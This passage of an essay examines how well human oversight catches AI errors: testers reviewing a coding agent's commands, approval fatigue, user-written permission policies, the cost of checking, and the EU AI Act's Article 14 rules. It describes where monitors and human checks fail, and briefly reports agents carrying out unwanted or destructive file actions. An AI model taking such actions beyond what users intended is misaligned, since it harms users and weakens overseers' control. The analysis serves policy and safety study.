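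An automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. According to the published counts, testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the checker blocked (15 percent), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5 percent). The commands that the checker missed were also harder for people to spot, as are the close lookalikes that pass a strict face recognition threshold.

The company that sells the agent published these results when it announced that most users would no longer have to approve each action. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. A checker can also catch more dangerous commands by blocking more safe ones, which the 89 percent figure doesn't reflect. But the human result is so low that people would have to be several times more careful with their own code to match the checker.

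Other studies help to explain the low figure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners may approve requests repeatedly because of fatigue, habit or deadlines rather than growing trust, although interviews and surveys can miss what people do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

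Letting people set rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users decided which kinds of action an agent could always take, never take, or take only after asking. This design blocked fewer unwanted actions than asking the user at the time. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that the agent carried out under it.

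People seem to pay more attention when they have a real choice. When Anthropic's agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They are evidently reading the plans, but this doesn't prove that they catch more errors, because many who reject a plan may just prefer another approach.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. Interrupting can work when a mistake unfolds slowly and the user can undo it, but it doesn't help when a command deletes a database in a second.

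### When errors become rare

As an AI improves, it becomes reasonable to check fewer of its outputs, and a larger share of its remaining errors then goes uncaught. The table shows this for 10,000 outputs, assuming a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors in the outputs she checks.

| | Errors by the AI | Outputs checked | Errors caught | Errors left | Checks per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
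| AI wrong 10% of the time | 1,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 200 | 12.5 |
| AI wrong 1% of the time, same checking | 100 | 10,000 | 80 | 20 | 125 |
| AI wrong 1% of the time, one in ten checked | 100 | 1,000 | 8 | 92 | 125 |

If each check takes $10 of the reviewer's time, catching an error costs $125 with the first AI and $1,250 with the second. If an uncaught error costs $500, she should check everything from the first and nothing from the second. A reviewer who checks only one output in ten after learning that the error rate has fallen to 1 percent is responding reasonably. Fewer errors remain than before (92 instead of 200), but the review now catches 8 percent of the AI's errors instead of 80 percent, so it is not a strong safeguard.

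More checking is justified when an error could kill someone or put an innocent person in jail. If each error costs $1 million, checking every output is worthwhile even if the AI is wrong only once in 10,000 outputs. But a reviewer would then have to look at 10,000 outputs to find one error, and people are bad at staying alert for that long. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to see, in which case the reviewer would catch fewer than 80 percent of them.

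A better AI can reduce total errors even if people stop catching its mistakes. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated nurses' decisions using data on how people rely on AI. As the AI's accuracy rose from 50 to 90 percent, average reliance rose by only about 8 percentage points. For novices with complex tasks, the final error rate fell from 41 to 9 percent. With the better AI, though, their error rate was almost the same as the AI's own 10 percent, so their review added very little. These results depend on the assumptions of the simulation, which didn't include an AI with an error rate far below 10 percent.

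An organisation can have good reason to reduce routine checking after disclosing a low error rate, but it needs some other protection against the worst errors. For example, it could reserve human attention for irreversible actions or test reviewers with planted errors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

### Two people and a duty of awareness

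The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing, hiring and medicine. Its *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to provide these systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

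Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because a reviewer can believe she is prone to it and still accept every match. In the experiments by Fysh and Bindemann, students who had to check each pair of faces carefully still followed wrong labels. Article 14 also doesn't require that reviewers receive an error rate. Understanding a system's limits could include knowing its error rate, but a general warning might satisfy the wording.

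*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that an organisation's compliance is hard to test. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists. But to find out whether reviewers rely on the system too much, she would need cases where someone knows the right answer, and for many decisions nobody does.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a search for a face from a security camera. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Two reviewers as accurate as Edakoth's untrained volunteers would both accept about 4 percent of the hardest false matches if their mistakes were unrelated, compared with 21 percent for one reviewer. The rule requires separate verification, but it doesn't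 expressly bar the second reviewer from knowing the first one's verdict.

The rule can also reject true matches. Those volunteers accepted 67 percent of true pairs, so two of them working independently would both confirm only about 45 percent. This low rate is a reason to use skilled reviewers, and it may also explain why some agencies would want to avoid the rule.

Article 14's two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or deportation. A country that uses the exception may be able to let one officer confirm a match alone, although the rest of Article 14 would still apply.

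None of these duties is in force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, set new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 at the latest for systems that public authorities already use by the relevant date above.

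Other systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A police force that installs face recognition software in 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to meet the two-person rule, unless it makes such a change sooner.

### Does requiring a human reviewer do more harm than good?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people can't do. The policies therefore give false assurance that a person will catch the mistakes, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and suppliers to avoid blame.

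The Home Office defended a biased face recognition algorithm by pointing to human reviewers whom the laboratory hadn't tested, and the sheriff's office that runs Florida's face recognition system placed all liability on the arresting officer.

Green proposes requiring an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

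*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is more hopeful about individual reviewers, arguing that oversight can work if the reviewer has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. By this standard, the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets failed because officers had no time to learn anything about the person. An immigration officer who is allowed to disregard a birth certificate has the power to correct a mistake but little reason to use it. Disclosing an error rate meets only part of the knowledge condition and none of the other three.

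There are other reasons to keep a person involved. Reviewers can use evidence that the AI never had, such as a patient's history or a suspect's alibi. Even weak reviewers stop some errors, as Edakoth's volunteers did. A legal duty to review a match also gives a court something to examine when an arrest goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as work that several people and organisations can share, and counts the harm that human intervention causes as well as the harm it prevents.

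These arguments support keeping reviewers who have time, authority and independent evidence. They don't answer Green's objection to a rule that merely requires a person to be present. His proposal would allow human review wherever an agency can show that it works, so the two sides mainly disagree about what should happen when nobody has tested it. The results from face matching, medicine and coding agents favour Green on that point. In each field, reviewers missed many errors that an organisation might have expected them to catch, and it took tests with known answers to show this.
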